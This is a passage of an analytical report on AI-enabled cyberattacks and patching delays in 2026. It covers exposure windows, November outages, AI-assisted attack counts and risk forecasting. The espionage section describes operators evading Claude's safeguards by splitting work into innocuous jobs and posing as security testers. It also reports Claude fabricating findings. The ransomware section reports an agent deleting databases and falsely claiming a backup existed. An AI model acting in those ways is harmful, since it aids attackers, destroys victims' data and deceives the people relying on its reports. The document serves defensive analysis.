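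Abbasi, who leads threat research at Qualys, concludes that more staff, more tools or better procedures cannot close the gap, and recommends software that fixes flaws autonomously. Verizon had suggested that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, meaning a limit on what any process with human triage, approvals and maintenance hours can achieve.

Abbasi's numbers make me doubt that there is a fixed limit. The backlog at day 28 started at 31 million of 68.7 million instances, or about 45%. If both figures are for 2022, as they appear to be, organizations cut the share to 27% in two years before it rose to 35%. One bad year doesn't show that they had reached a limit. The evidence for a limit is stronger for the first week after a KEV listing. Among critical flaws, the share still open on day 7 rose from 56% in 2022 to 63% in 2025.

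The records also track machines rather than staff, so they can't show what additional staff would achieve. Hendrix and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors, so the bank evidently thinks labor matters, but the hiring alone doesn't show whether the contractors got its machines patched sooner.

Some of the delay seems to come from process rather than staffing. For one flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, the software that runs many routers and switches, the median time to close an instance was 232 days, even though attackers had started exploiting it a month before its disclosure. Updating a router can cut off everyone behind it, and a larger security team doesn't change that. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a popular programming framework, the average time to close an instance was 266 days, 5.4 times the median. Many machines therefore got the fix fairly soon, while others waited much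 longer. Qualys blames such delays on forgotten servers, remote laptops and machines whose owners had put off the work, some of which a larger team could find.

Maintenance hours and old equipment were slowing patching long before 2025, and there is little reason to think they got worse that year. They explain why patching was already slow better than why it became slower. Higher volume does explain the slowdown, but only because teams had no spare time to handle it. The median stayed at nine days, which fits this account, since teams seem to have kept up with the easy or urgent machines and left more of the others for later.

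Atkinson, who works from Verizon's figures, likewise says that findings are increasing while the ability to fix them is stagnant. Atkinson's employer is a nonprofit, while Qualys sells the autonomous remediation it recommends. So does its competitor Tenable, whose *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every product category, more than half of affected machines were still unfixed. The vendors' commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong. But to justify their products, they need to show both that people patch slowly and that an agent would patch safely, and the second is harder to show.

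### How soon attackers arrive

The commonly quoted figures for time to exploit seem to contradict each other. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean of −7 days for 2025, based on research by Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, 2026). But *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days in VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

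A few very early attacks can make a mean negative. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch, a second 10 days after and a third 29 days after. The mean is −7 days and the median is 10. A team that patches within a week would still be in time for two of the three. VulnCheck's list also includes many flaws in less prominent software. A third of its entries are in systems for managing websites, such as WordPress and its plugins. Attackers may take months to start exploiting these flaws.

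#### Zero-days

Better patch installation can't prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists. Garrity found that 23.43% of the newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE appeared, compared with 28.93% in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. So exploited zero-days did not surge through 2025, and the negative mean doesn't imply that they did.

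Excluding zero-days improves defenders' record only somewhat. Qualys examined 52 prominent flaws with well-documented attacks and found that for 88% of them, the average organization took longer to patch than attackers took to exploit the flaw. Attackers had exploited 26 of the 52 before disclosure, so defenders could not have patched those in time. Defenders were also slower than attackers on about 20 of the other 26. Qualys acknowledges that these flaws may not be typical, because it could include only those whose history researchers had worked out in detail.

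Patching quickly also matters after a zero-day attack, because other attackers start exploiting the same flaw. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the patch was released, and at least three more did so afterward, Help Net Security reports. Whoever holds a secret exploit will probably use it on more valuable targets than a small hospital. The hospital has more to fear from groups that attack after the patch is released, and installing the patch protects it from them.

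#### Flaws that already have a patch

Attackers can move fast once a flaw is public. Greig describes a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) involving a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. One group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day.

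An AI research agent had found that dangerous flaw. An organization that patched within three days got rid of it before those groups used it, but one that took 60 days would have been exposed for at least 56 days to attackers who may never have found the flaw themselves. Better discovery of flaws can therefore leave the slowest organizations worse off, at least until they install the fix.

It is less clear whether such quick attacks have become more common. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws were known to have been exploited within 31 days of publication. This is in line with Garrity's counts for 2024 and 2025, although attackers had far more flaws to choose from. But Rapid7 (2026), another security firm, found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious flaws rose from 71 flaws in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Rapid7 counts only flaws with high severity scores, while VulnCheck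 counts all flaws, so quick attacks may have shifted toward more serious flaws without increasing in number.

Neither count covers the fall of 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) that November. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that Google's researchers found a tool on an attacker's server that watched popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each update had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it without human help. We can't tell from one tool how often such attacks succeed, but it removes the main reason for a delay after a patch, which is that a skilled person had to study the patch.

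### What faster exploits do to the exposure window

Suppose an organization installs a patch on day 43, Verizon's median for full remediation. The median is for full remediation, so it describes an organization's slowest machine better than its typical one. The table shows what happens if attackers get faster, and if the organization then takes half as long to patch. The exploit dates are illustrative.

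| Installation | First exploit | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Day 43 | Day 20 | 23 days |
| Day 43 | Day 2 | 41 days |
| Day 21.5 | Day 20 | 1.5 days |
| Day 21.5 | Day 2 | 19.5 days |
| Day 43 | 10 days before the patch | 53 days |
| Day 21.5 | 10 days before the patch | 31.5 days |

Halving the installation time almost eliminates the window of exposure if attackers need 20 days, but cuts it only by about half if they need two. In the two-day case, the organization would have to install by day 25, 42% sooner than before, to get back to the original 23-day window. With a zero-day, even instant installation would leave the 10 days of exposure before the patch existed.

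Once an exploit arrives on day 2, attackers have little to gain from more speed, because having it on the day of the patch would add only two days to the 41-day window. The organization's own delay now accounts for nearly all of that window, so further improvements in exploit-writing agents matter less, while each day saved on installation matters as much as before.

Attackers can still gain by making more attempts. If agents also let them try twice as often, an organization that has halved its installation time faces as many attempts in 19.5 days as it used to face in 39, or 70% more than in its original 23-day window.

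Deadlines have become much shorter as a result. In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the affected machine is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four, agencies have three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. If an exploit appears on day 2, attackers still have one day to use it before the deadline.

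The order also lets agencies put off lower-risk flaws, which may be the more useful part for a small team. The order doesn't apply to the hospital, but CISA suggests that other organizations use the same approach. The hospital's employee could follow the ranking without any AI. Meeting the three-day deadline would be harder, because the hospital installs updates once a month.

### Automatic updates and the November outages

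Automatic updates are the simplest way to save labor here. The software maker sends out the update and each machine installs it, as phones and web browsers do. If the hospital's records program had updated itself on April 27, the exposure window would have been 16 days instead of 55, and shortening it further would have been up to the maker. Makers often send an update to a small share of machines first and stop if those machines have problems.

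The objection is that a faulty update can reach many organizations before any of them has tested it. This objection became stronger in November 2026, when a series of large outages coincided with the rush to patch. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine that occurred within six days. The table gives the causes reported there, except Microsoft's, which comes from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

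| Date | Organization | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft 365 | Partly a failure during a server upgrade |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Possibly a new router, which overloaded a network |
| November 13 | Workday | A backup site wrote to live databases |
| November 13 | Anthropic | None given |
| November 16 | United Airlines | None given |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
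| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | A patch for vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | None given |

Only the NSA's outage is explicitly linked to patching a vulnerability. Wall Street executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress that patching caused the outages, and they may have unpublished information about the other cases. Senator Mark Warner also blamed hurried patching. But the research chief of Downdetector, a site that collects outage reports, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). The Trump administration said it had no indication that the outages were linked.

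The NSA case shows that a security patch can disrupt even an organization with plenty of experts. But the nine cases together are weak evidence that hurried patching has become a major cause of outages, because routers, backups and ordinary updates also fail in years without a rush to patch. To judge the risk, we would also need to know how many hurried patches worked, and nobody has published that number.

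A rough calculation for the hospital shows when haste pays. Suppose it gets 100 updates a year, and one in 200 would cause a day's outage costing $50,000 that careful testing would have prevented. Installing everything at once then costs an average of $25,000 a year. A successful attack costs $1 million, as before, so immediate installation is worth it if it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than 2.5 percentage points. When that chance was only 2% in total, the hospital was right to wait. At 30%, it should install at once even if doing so prevents only a tenth of the attacks. (All these figures are illustrative, and they ignore harm to patients, which can follow from outages and attacks alike.)

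Only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were known to be exploited or likely to be. If the hospital could identify the seven updates that fix such flaws and install only those immediately, the expected cost of outages would fall from $25,000 to $1,750, and most of the protection would remain. An agent that sorts updates correctly might therefore help more than one that installs them all quickly.

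An agent could do more than automatic updates do. It could keep the inventory, try each update on a copy of the system, install it on a few machines, watch for errors and restore the old version if something breaks. This would cover much of the work that small organizations lack the staff to do. In the 2025 Hack The Box matches, agents that patched flaws often damaged the services they were protecting, but they were changing settings on a live machine within 15 minutes. Installing a finished patch and undoing it if necessary should be easier.

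There seem to be no independent tests of agents that patch an organization's live machines. A useful test would randomly assign similar organizations to agent-run or ordinary patching, then compare the time to patch, outages and the number of machines missed. Average speed alone would be a poor measure, because an agent with an incomplete inventory could patch every machine it knew about and still miss a vulnerable application, as Equifax did.

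Agents also can't decide to take a ward's records offline on a Tuesday afternoon. Somebody at the hospital has to give permission, either each time or in advance, and accept that some updates will go wrong. If the hospital requires a person to approve every update, the agent will often finish its tests in an hour and then wait until the first Friday of the month.

An outside provider could run the agent for the hospital, but providers are slow to fix some flaws too. Tenable found that remote-management tools, which IT providers use to maintain their customers' machines, were among the products with the largest share of unfixed flaws. Help Net Security reports that breaches involving third parties rose 60% in Verizon's data and made up nearly half of the total. An attacker who gets into the provider's management tool can reach the hospital through it, even if the provider has installed every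 patch on the hospital's own machines.

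## What recorded attacks show

If agents have made neglected systems worth attacking, more organizations should be reporting attacks by now. In the fall of 2026, security agencies in several countries said more organizations were reporting them.

### Warnings and counts from fall 2026

On November 3, Britain's NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). On November 24, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

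The two statements are compatible because the attackers mostly weren't using newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's second statement, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, attributes the incidents to old weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, which an agent can find in minutes. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks," which connect a model to hacking tools, as Booz Allen's harness did. Security professionals designed these frameworks to test their own defenses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers run them cheaply on open models or on illegally resold access to closed ones.

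The NCSC added that these attacks are easy to detect, at least for now, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is more reassuring for the technology company than for the hospital, which is vulnerable because it has nobody to carry out good practice or watch for attacks. An earlier NCSC assessment had predicted roughly this pattern, with AI tools increasing attacks on unpatched systems by 2027.

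Companies in Japan must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it, and this fall the country's privacy regulator released preliminary counts for the first time. The table uses figures from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The April-to-August count and the daily rates are calculated from those figures.

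| Period | Reports of unauthorized access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's and 15 times the previous year's. The counts leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the real totals are probably higher.

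American agencies have been less specific. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world, including governments and police. (The Trump administration has ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

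The FBI recommends that organizations let their systems cut off stolen accounts and infected machines automatically, and have staff review the decision afterward. This would suit the hospital, where nobody is at work on Saturday night. But to guard against prompt injection, the FBI also advises against letting AI tools that read outside material, such as emails, change settings without a person's approval. The hospital could follow both recommendations by having a fixed rule, rather than the agent that reads the emails, disconnect the machine.

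Many of the warnings mention Artex, a free testing tool released in July. It disappeared from GitHub on October 8, but ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count in which 90% of the 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November first appeared after its removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers, but it does show that withdrawing a tool achieves little once people have copies.

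### An espionage campaign with Claude Code

Individual cases are better evidence than the warnings of how much of the work agents do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

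The operators were skilled and well funded. They built a system that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to copies of Claude Code, so that no single job looked malicious. They also told the model that they worked for security companies and were testing defenses. Their hacking tools were mostly standard open-source ones.

People chose the targets. The agents mapped each network, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Even if each hour of agent work took ten minutes of the operator's time, one operator could supervise six intrusions at once.

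That calculation leaves out the time the operators spent checking the agent's claims. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or "secrets" that were already public. An experienced spy can test a password and move on, but an unskilled attacker might waste days on an invented discovery.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, a figure that critics doubted, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. The estimate may be too high because Anthropic can see activity in Claude but not what the operators did with other tools, so it may have missed some of the human work. The percentage also depends on how one counts the work, since choosing a target takes a person a moment but may matter more than a thousand automated scans.

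Anthropic noticed the campaign because it went on for so long, and spent the next ten days banning accounts and notifying victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would have been monitoring its use. The report concludes that less experienced groups could now mount similar attacks. That may be true, but this case is weak evidence because experts built the system that made the agents useful.

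### Ransomware that nobody could undo

An attack from June 2026 is closer to the case of a low-skill attacker. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes it as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The cloud-security firm Sysdig calls the operator JadePuffer.

The agent got into a neglected server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords, and then attacked a second server, which held a company's database, using weaknesses that had been public for years. When one login failed, the agent worked out why and had a fix running 31 seconds later. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note.

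The claim that the agent ran the attack "from beginning to end" needs some qualification. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). The agent also had an administrator's password for the database, but Sysdig never saw it steal one. Somebody may have obtained the password in an earlier break-in, in which case a person did one of the hardest parts of the attack.

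The agent then handled the extortion badly. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The agent wrote in a code comment that the data was already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. The payment address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, which the model may have reproduced from its training data.

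Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, sees these mistakes as the work of an amateur. Walton thinks the operator failed to provide a Bitcoin address, according to Scholes (2026) in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*. But the address belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, and Clark can't rule out that the operator controls it. The missing key is stronger evidence of inexperience, because a professional would want victims to know that paying works.

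Clark concludes that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now run ransomware. This looks about right for destroying a company's data, but getting paid for it evidently still took skills that neither the operator nor the agent had. In the earlier condition for a profitable attack, p × V > C, the agent lowered the cost C but may also have lowered the value V to zero.

This would protect organizations if criminals noticed it, but an operator who doesn't understand why no money arrives may keep trying, particularly when stolen computing accounts make each attempt almost free. Sysdig has since reported that JadePuffer moved on to ransomware that destroys AI models.

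It isn't entirely clear how Sysdig observed all this, but Clark mentions text planted for the agent to read and files captured in a "jail," so the first server was probably a decoy that Sysdig was watching. If so, this criminal case is the best documented because the agent happened to break into a security company's trap. The hospital has no such trap, and an attack that started there might have left nothing to study.

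### Cases that companies choose to publish

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes more cases, which the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

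A few cases can show what a lone criminal can do, but not how often lone criminals do it. Anthropic described these cases as the most notable and novel activity it had found and wrote that they "aren't typical misuse," WDBO reports. Among the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned by March, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This was the most common use, and it is much less dramatic than having an agent run a whole break-in.

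Published cases also overrepresent attackers who make mistakes. The person who used the same agent to break into 14 companies and edit a resume was unusually easy to identify. Skilled attackers who hide their use of AI and unskilled ones who give up after an hour are less likely to be reported.

### Which organizations attackers hit

The recorded attacks don't yet show whether understaffed organizations suffer more than others. The victims named in the news are mostly large. Greig lists incidents at several federal departments, including Defense, Treasury and Justice, and Xinhua names an airline, a life insurer and a video game publisher. But newspapers don't usually report break-ins at small organizations such as dental offices, and it isn't clear how many of the reported incidents involved AI.

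The Japanese data sort breaches by the number of people affected. Of the 830 breaches in early October, 588 (71%) affected fewer than 100,000 people each. The number of records stolen is a poor guide to how many security staff a company had, since an airline can lose a small file and an online shop with five employees can lose a million addresses. We therefore can't assume that the 588 smaller breaches were attacks on small companies.

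Even a count of break-ins by company size could be misleading. Suppose a bank has 10,000 machines that outsiders can reach and has neglected 0.1% of them, while a hospital has ten and has neglected 20%. That gives an attacker ten ways into the bank and two into the hospital. An agent that tries every machine may therefore get into more banks than hospitals, even though the hospitals are far worse defended. The difference shows up after the break-in, when the bank's staff notice the agent's activity and the hospital's only defender doesn't. To see whether staffing matters, researchers would need to compare what happens after break-ins as well as how many there are.

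Ransomware gangs often name their victims, which could help with this, but they mainly name those that refuse to pay, and some of their claims are false. Insurance losses come closer to measuring damage, but they cover only organizations that bought a policy. Many insurers require basic precautions before selling one, so the hospital might never appear in their data. For either source, the useful figure is the rate before and after the summer of 2026, such as losses per 1,000 organizations of a given size. A simple count will always include many small organizations because most organizations are small.

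If, as the NCSC says, good practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks it saw, the victims had neglected something. In *Cyber chief*, the agency blames years of "tech on the cheap." Organizations with few staff neglect more, so they are probably at greater risk. But large, well-staffed organizations neglect things too, as Equifax did.

### How much of the rise AI caused

In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that criminals and states were using AI in attacks, but that AI's effect on the overall number and severity of attacks was uncertain because causes are hard to establish. The data from the fall resolve part of that uncertainty.

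AI-assisted attacks can increase without any increase in total attacks. Suppose a country has 1,000 attacks one month, 100 of them with AI, and the next month has 400 with AI and 600 without. AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but the total hasn't changed because criminals have only switched tools. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, and Japan reported a rise in the total, but neither reported both. Nippon.com writes that many of the Japanese breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI, but doesn't give a share.

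The Japanese surge may also be smaller than it looks. At September's pace, the first 16 days of October would have brought about 160 reports, so there were roughly 670 extra. When attackers breach a cloud provider, each affected client may file its own report. Two such breaches affecting 335 clients each, for example, could account for all the extra reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) indicates that breaches of this kind are a growing problem there, but they don't easily explain why reports had already been rising every month since July.

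Companies also report breaches when they discover them, sometimes months after the break-in. Alarming headlines prompt more companies to check their systems, so reports can jump without a rise in attacks. A change in reporting rules would cause a similar jump, so anyone who uses these counts needs to check that the rules stayed the same. The regulator's preliminary counts may also include reports that it later corrects, which makes comparisons with earlier years less exact.

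Investigators can rarely prove that an attacker used AI. The FBI lists signs such as bursts of rapid requests and quick corrections after a failure, but ordinary scripts are fast as well. Artex sometimes leaves its own name in the victim's records, which makes it easy to recognize until an attacker changes the name. These difficulties can bias counts of AI-assisted attacks in both directions. Investigators miss careful attackers who use AI, but after an agency publishes a list of signs, they recognize attacks they would previously have recorded as ordinary.

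The sources also have interests that could bias their reports. Sysdig sells tools that detect attacks like JadePuffer's. Anthropic sells the model that the spies used and recommends more AI for defense, although reporting its own product's misuse is poor advertising. The NCSC, CISA and the FBI have no product to sell and handle incidents directly, so their agreement carries more weight. But they want organizations to take precautions, and they have published few numbers that outsiders could check.

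AI probably caused a real increase in attacks in the fall of 2026. Agencies in several countries described the same kind of attack within a few weeks, soon after a capable free tool came out. Japan's total rose at the same time, which would not have happened if criminals had only switched tools. How much of the increase AI caused is unknown, and Verizon's data on how breaches begin stop a year too early to help.

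Severity is even harder to judge. Six Japanese breaches since April each affected more than ten million people, and four of the six came in those 16 days of October. Attacks may be getting worse, or one large provider may have lost the data of several large clients. The regulator counted many people more than once in the Japanese total of 260 million, and leaking someone's address does much less harm than leaving a hospital without its records. Japan's regulator could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing how many employees each company had, whether it shared a breached provider with others, and what evidence of AI use investigators found.

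## Forecasting AI-enabled cyber risk

If the October jump in Japan's breach reports reflects a real rise in attacks, there may have been more attackers, more attempts per attacker, or a higher success rate. Forecasts should treat these separately because agents don't affect them all equally and defenders have direct control only over the success rate.

### Attackers, attempts and success rates

The number of successful attacks in a year is a product of three factors, and losses add a fourth:

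$$\text{successful attacks} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success}$$

$$\text{losses} = \text{successful attacks} \times \text{average loss}$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 attackers make 100 attempts each and 2% succeed, which gives 2,000 successful attacks. Agents then triple the number of attackers and let each one make five times as many attempts. The success rate falls by half because defenders also improve and many of the new attackers are unskilled. The 3,000 attackers now make 1.5 million attempts, and 1% of those succeed, which gives 15,000 successful attacks.

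Defenders in this example stop 99% of attempts instead of 98%, yet 7.5 times as many attacks succeed. To bring successful attacks back down to 2,000, they would have to cut the success rate to about 0.13%, or one attempt in 750.

Trials with novices, such as RAND's, help to estimate how many people could become attackers. Tests on simulated networks help to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, though most of these tests include no defenders. There is very little data on attempts per attacker, since victims rarely record failed attempts. A count of break-ins like Japan's measures only the product of these three factors, so very different combinations could produce the same count.

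#### Well-staffed and understaffed targets

Now suppose half of the attempts go to well-staffed organizations and half to understaffed ones. The first two columns of the table have the same totals as before. In the third, defenders have brought the overall success rate down to 0.13%. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

| | Before agents | With agents | After better defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on each group | 50,000 | 750,000 | 750,000 |
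| Success rate, well-staffed | 1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Success rate, understaffed | 3% | 1.95% | about 0.26% |
| Successful attacks, well-staffed | 500 | 375 | 75 |
| Successful attacks, understaffed | 1,500 | 14,625 | 1,925 |
| All successful attacks | 2,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 |

When agents arrive, successful attacks on well-staffed organizations fall by a quarter, while those on understaffed organizations rise almost tenfold. Understaffed organizations also stop a larger share of attempts than before, but the improvement is far too little to offset a 15-fold increase in attempts. In the last column, the total returns to its starting level, but understaffed organizations still suffer 28% more successful attacks than before.

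Total financial losses hide the harm to understaffed organizations even more. If a successful attack costs a well-staffed organization $1 million and an understaffed one $50,000, total losses rise from $575 million to about $1.1 billion, then fall to $171 million. A government that tracked only the total would see a 70% drop over the whole period, even though losses at understaffed organizations rose.

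### How fast agents are improving

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. AISI estimates it using narrow tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the models on all the tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time to estimate how long the time horizon takes to double.

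In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one, so going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 39 months and 23 months, respectively.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Mythos Preview's perfect score on AISI's longest tasks came about half a year after the release of Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model for security work at the time, so this comparison makes progress look somewhat faster than it was. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

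The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The estimates are close, but all three groups use much the same method and probably many of the same models, so they could share the same errors.

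#### The token limit

AISI limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how long it can work. A fixed limit makes new models comparable with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

The token limit matters more as tasks get longer. In July, AISI compared how long 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks take humans with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. Longer tasks generally needed more tokens. A model limited to 2.5 million tokens will therefore run out and fail some long tasks, making its measured time horizon too short.

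Attackers can exceed this token limit. With 50 million tokens, 20 times the limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Horizons measured with the limit are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating what someone with a modest budget can do.

#### The December update

The Zero Energy results of December 1 are AISI's latest evidence, but they don't give a new doubling time because AISI has no precise measure of how much harder this network is than its earlier ones. AISI spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Thesis9 reports that AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upward this year and sees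 no evidence of a slowdown. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 4.7 months is therefore more likely to underestimate the pace of progress than to overestimate it, at least for the next few months.

Further doublings of the time horizon may matter little for the invented hospital. If breaking in takes an expert two hours, a model with a three-hour horizon can probably already do it, and a 12-hour horizon adds nothing. Sanabria (2026) observes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most CTF challenges because criminals want easy money. Longer horizons mostly increase the risk to better-defended organizations. The hospital's risk depends more on how many people can run a model that is already good enough and how much each attempt costs them.

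AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, this means the best open model handles tasks between about a third and a little over half as long as the best closed one. This lag does not protect a target that both can break into.

### A risk model with the same factors

The fullest published attempt to quantify these factors is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators. It models nine kinds of attack and estimates, for each, the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

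They divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, and estimated the risk without AI from past cases and threat reports. Then they asked how each factor would change if models reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench. For one of the nine scenarios, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew a value for each factor from its estimated range and multiplied the values to get a range for total losses.

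In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the estimated risk, and AI with perfect benchmark scores raised it significantly further. All four factors contributed. AI did not consistently help low-skill attackers more than skilled ones, which is some evidence against assuming that novices always gain most.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts' answers support this advice, because the experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Multiplying these four factors compounds the uncertainty. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If better agents push all four up together, it could be wrong by a factor of 16.

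The model also needs new inputs, because Cybench has become so easy that it can't register any further increase in risk. Murray and colleagues' method would work with newer tests, but experts would have to redo all the estimates.

### Scoring the forecasts that are due

In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast the next two years, a period that has now ended. Its main judgment was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, which means a probability of at least 95% on the British government's scale for such phrases. The forecast was probably right about individual techniques, but nobody can score it properly, because the NCSC didn't say which count of attacks to check it against and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found the effect on total attacks uncertain.

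Two more specific judgments were fairly accurate. The NCSC thought advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and the espionage campaign that used Claude Code came in September 2025. The NCSC also expected novices to gain most in phishing, moderately in tools and exploits, and not at all in moving from machine to machine inside a network. That roughly fits RAND's trial, in which almost no novices completed the harder attacks with chatbots. JadePuffer's agent did move from one server to a second, but that was five months after the forecast period ended.

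The NCSC's reasoning held up less well. The agency expected progress to depend on good training data about exploits, which would favor states that had collected a lot of malicious software, but Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for security work. The NCSC had warned that its forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI, and that assumption failed.

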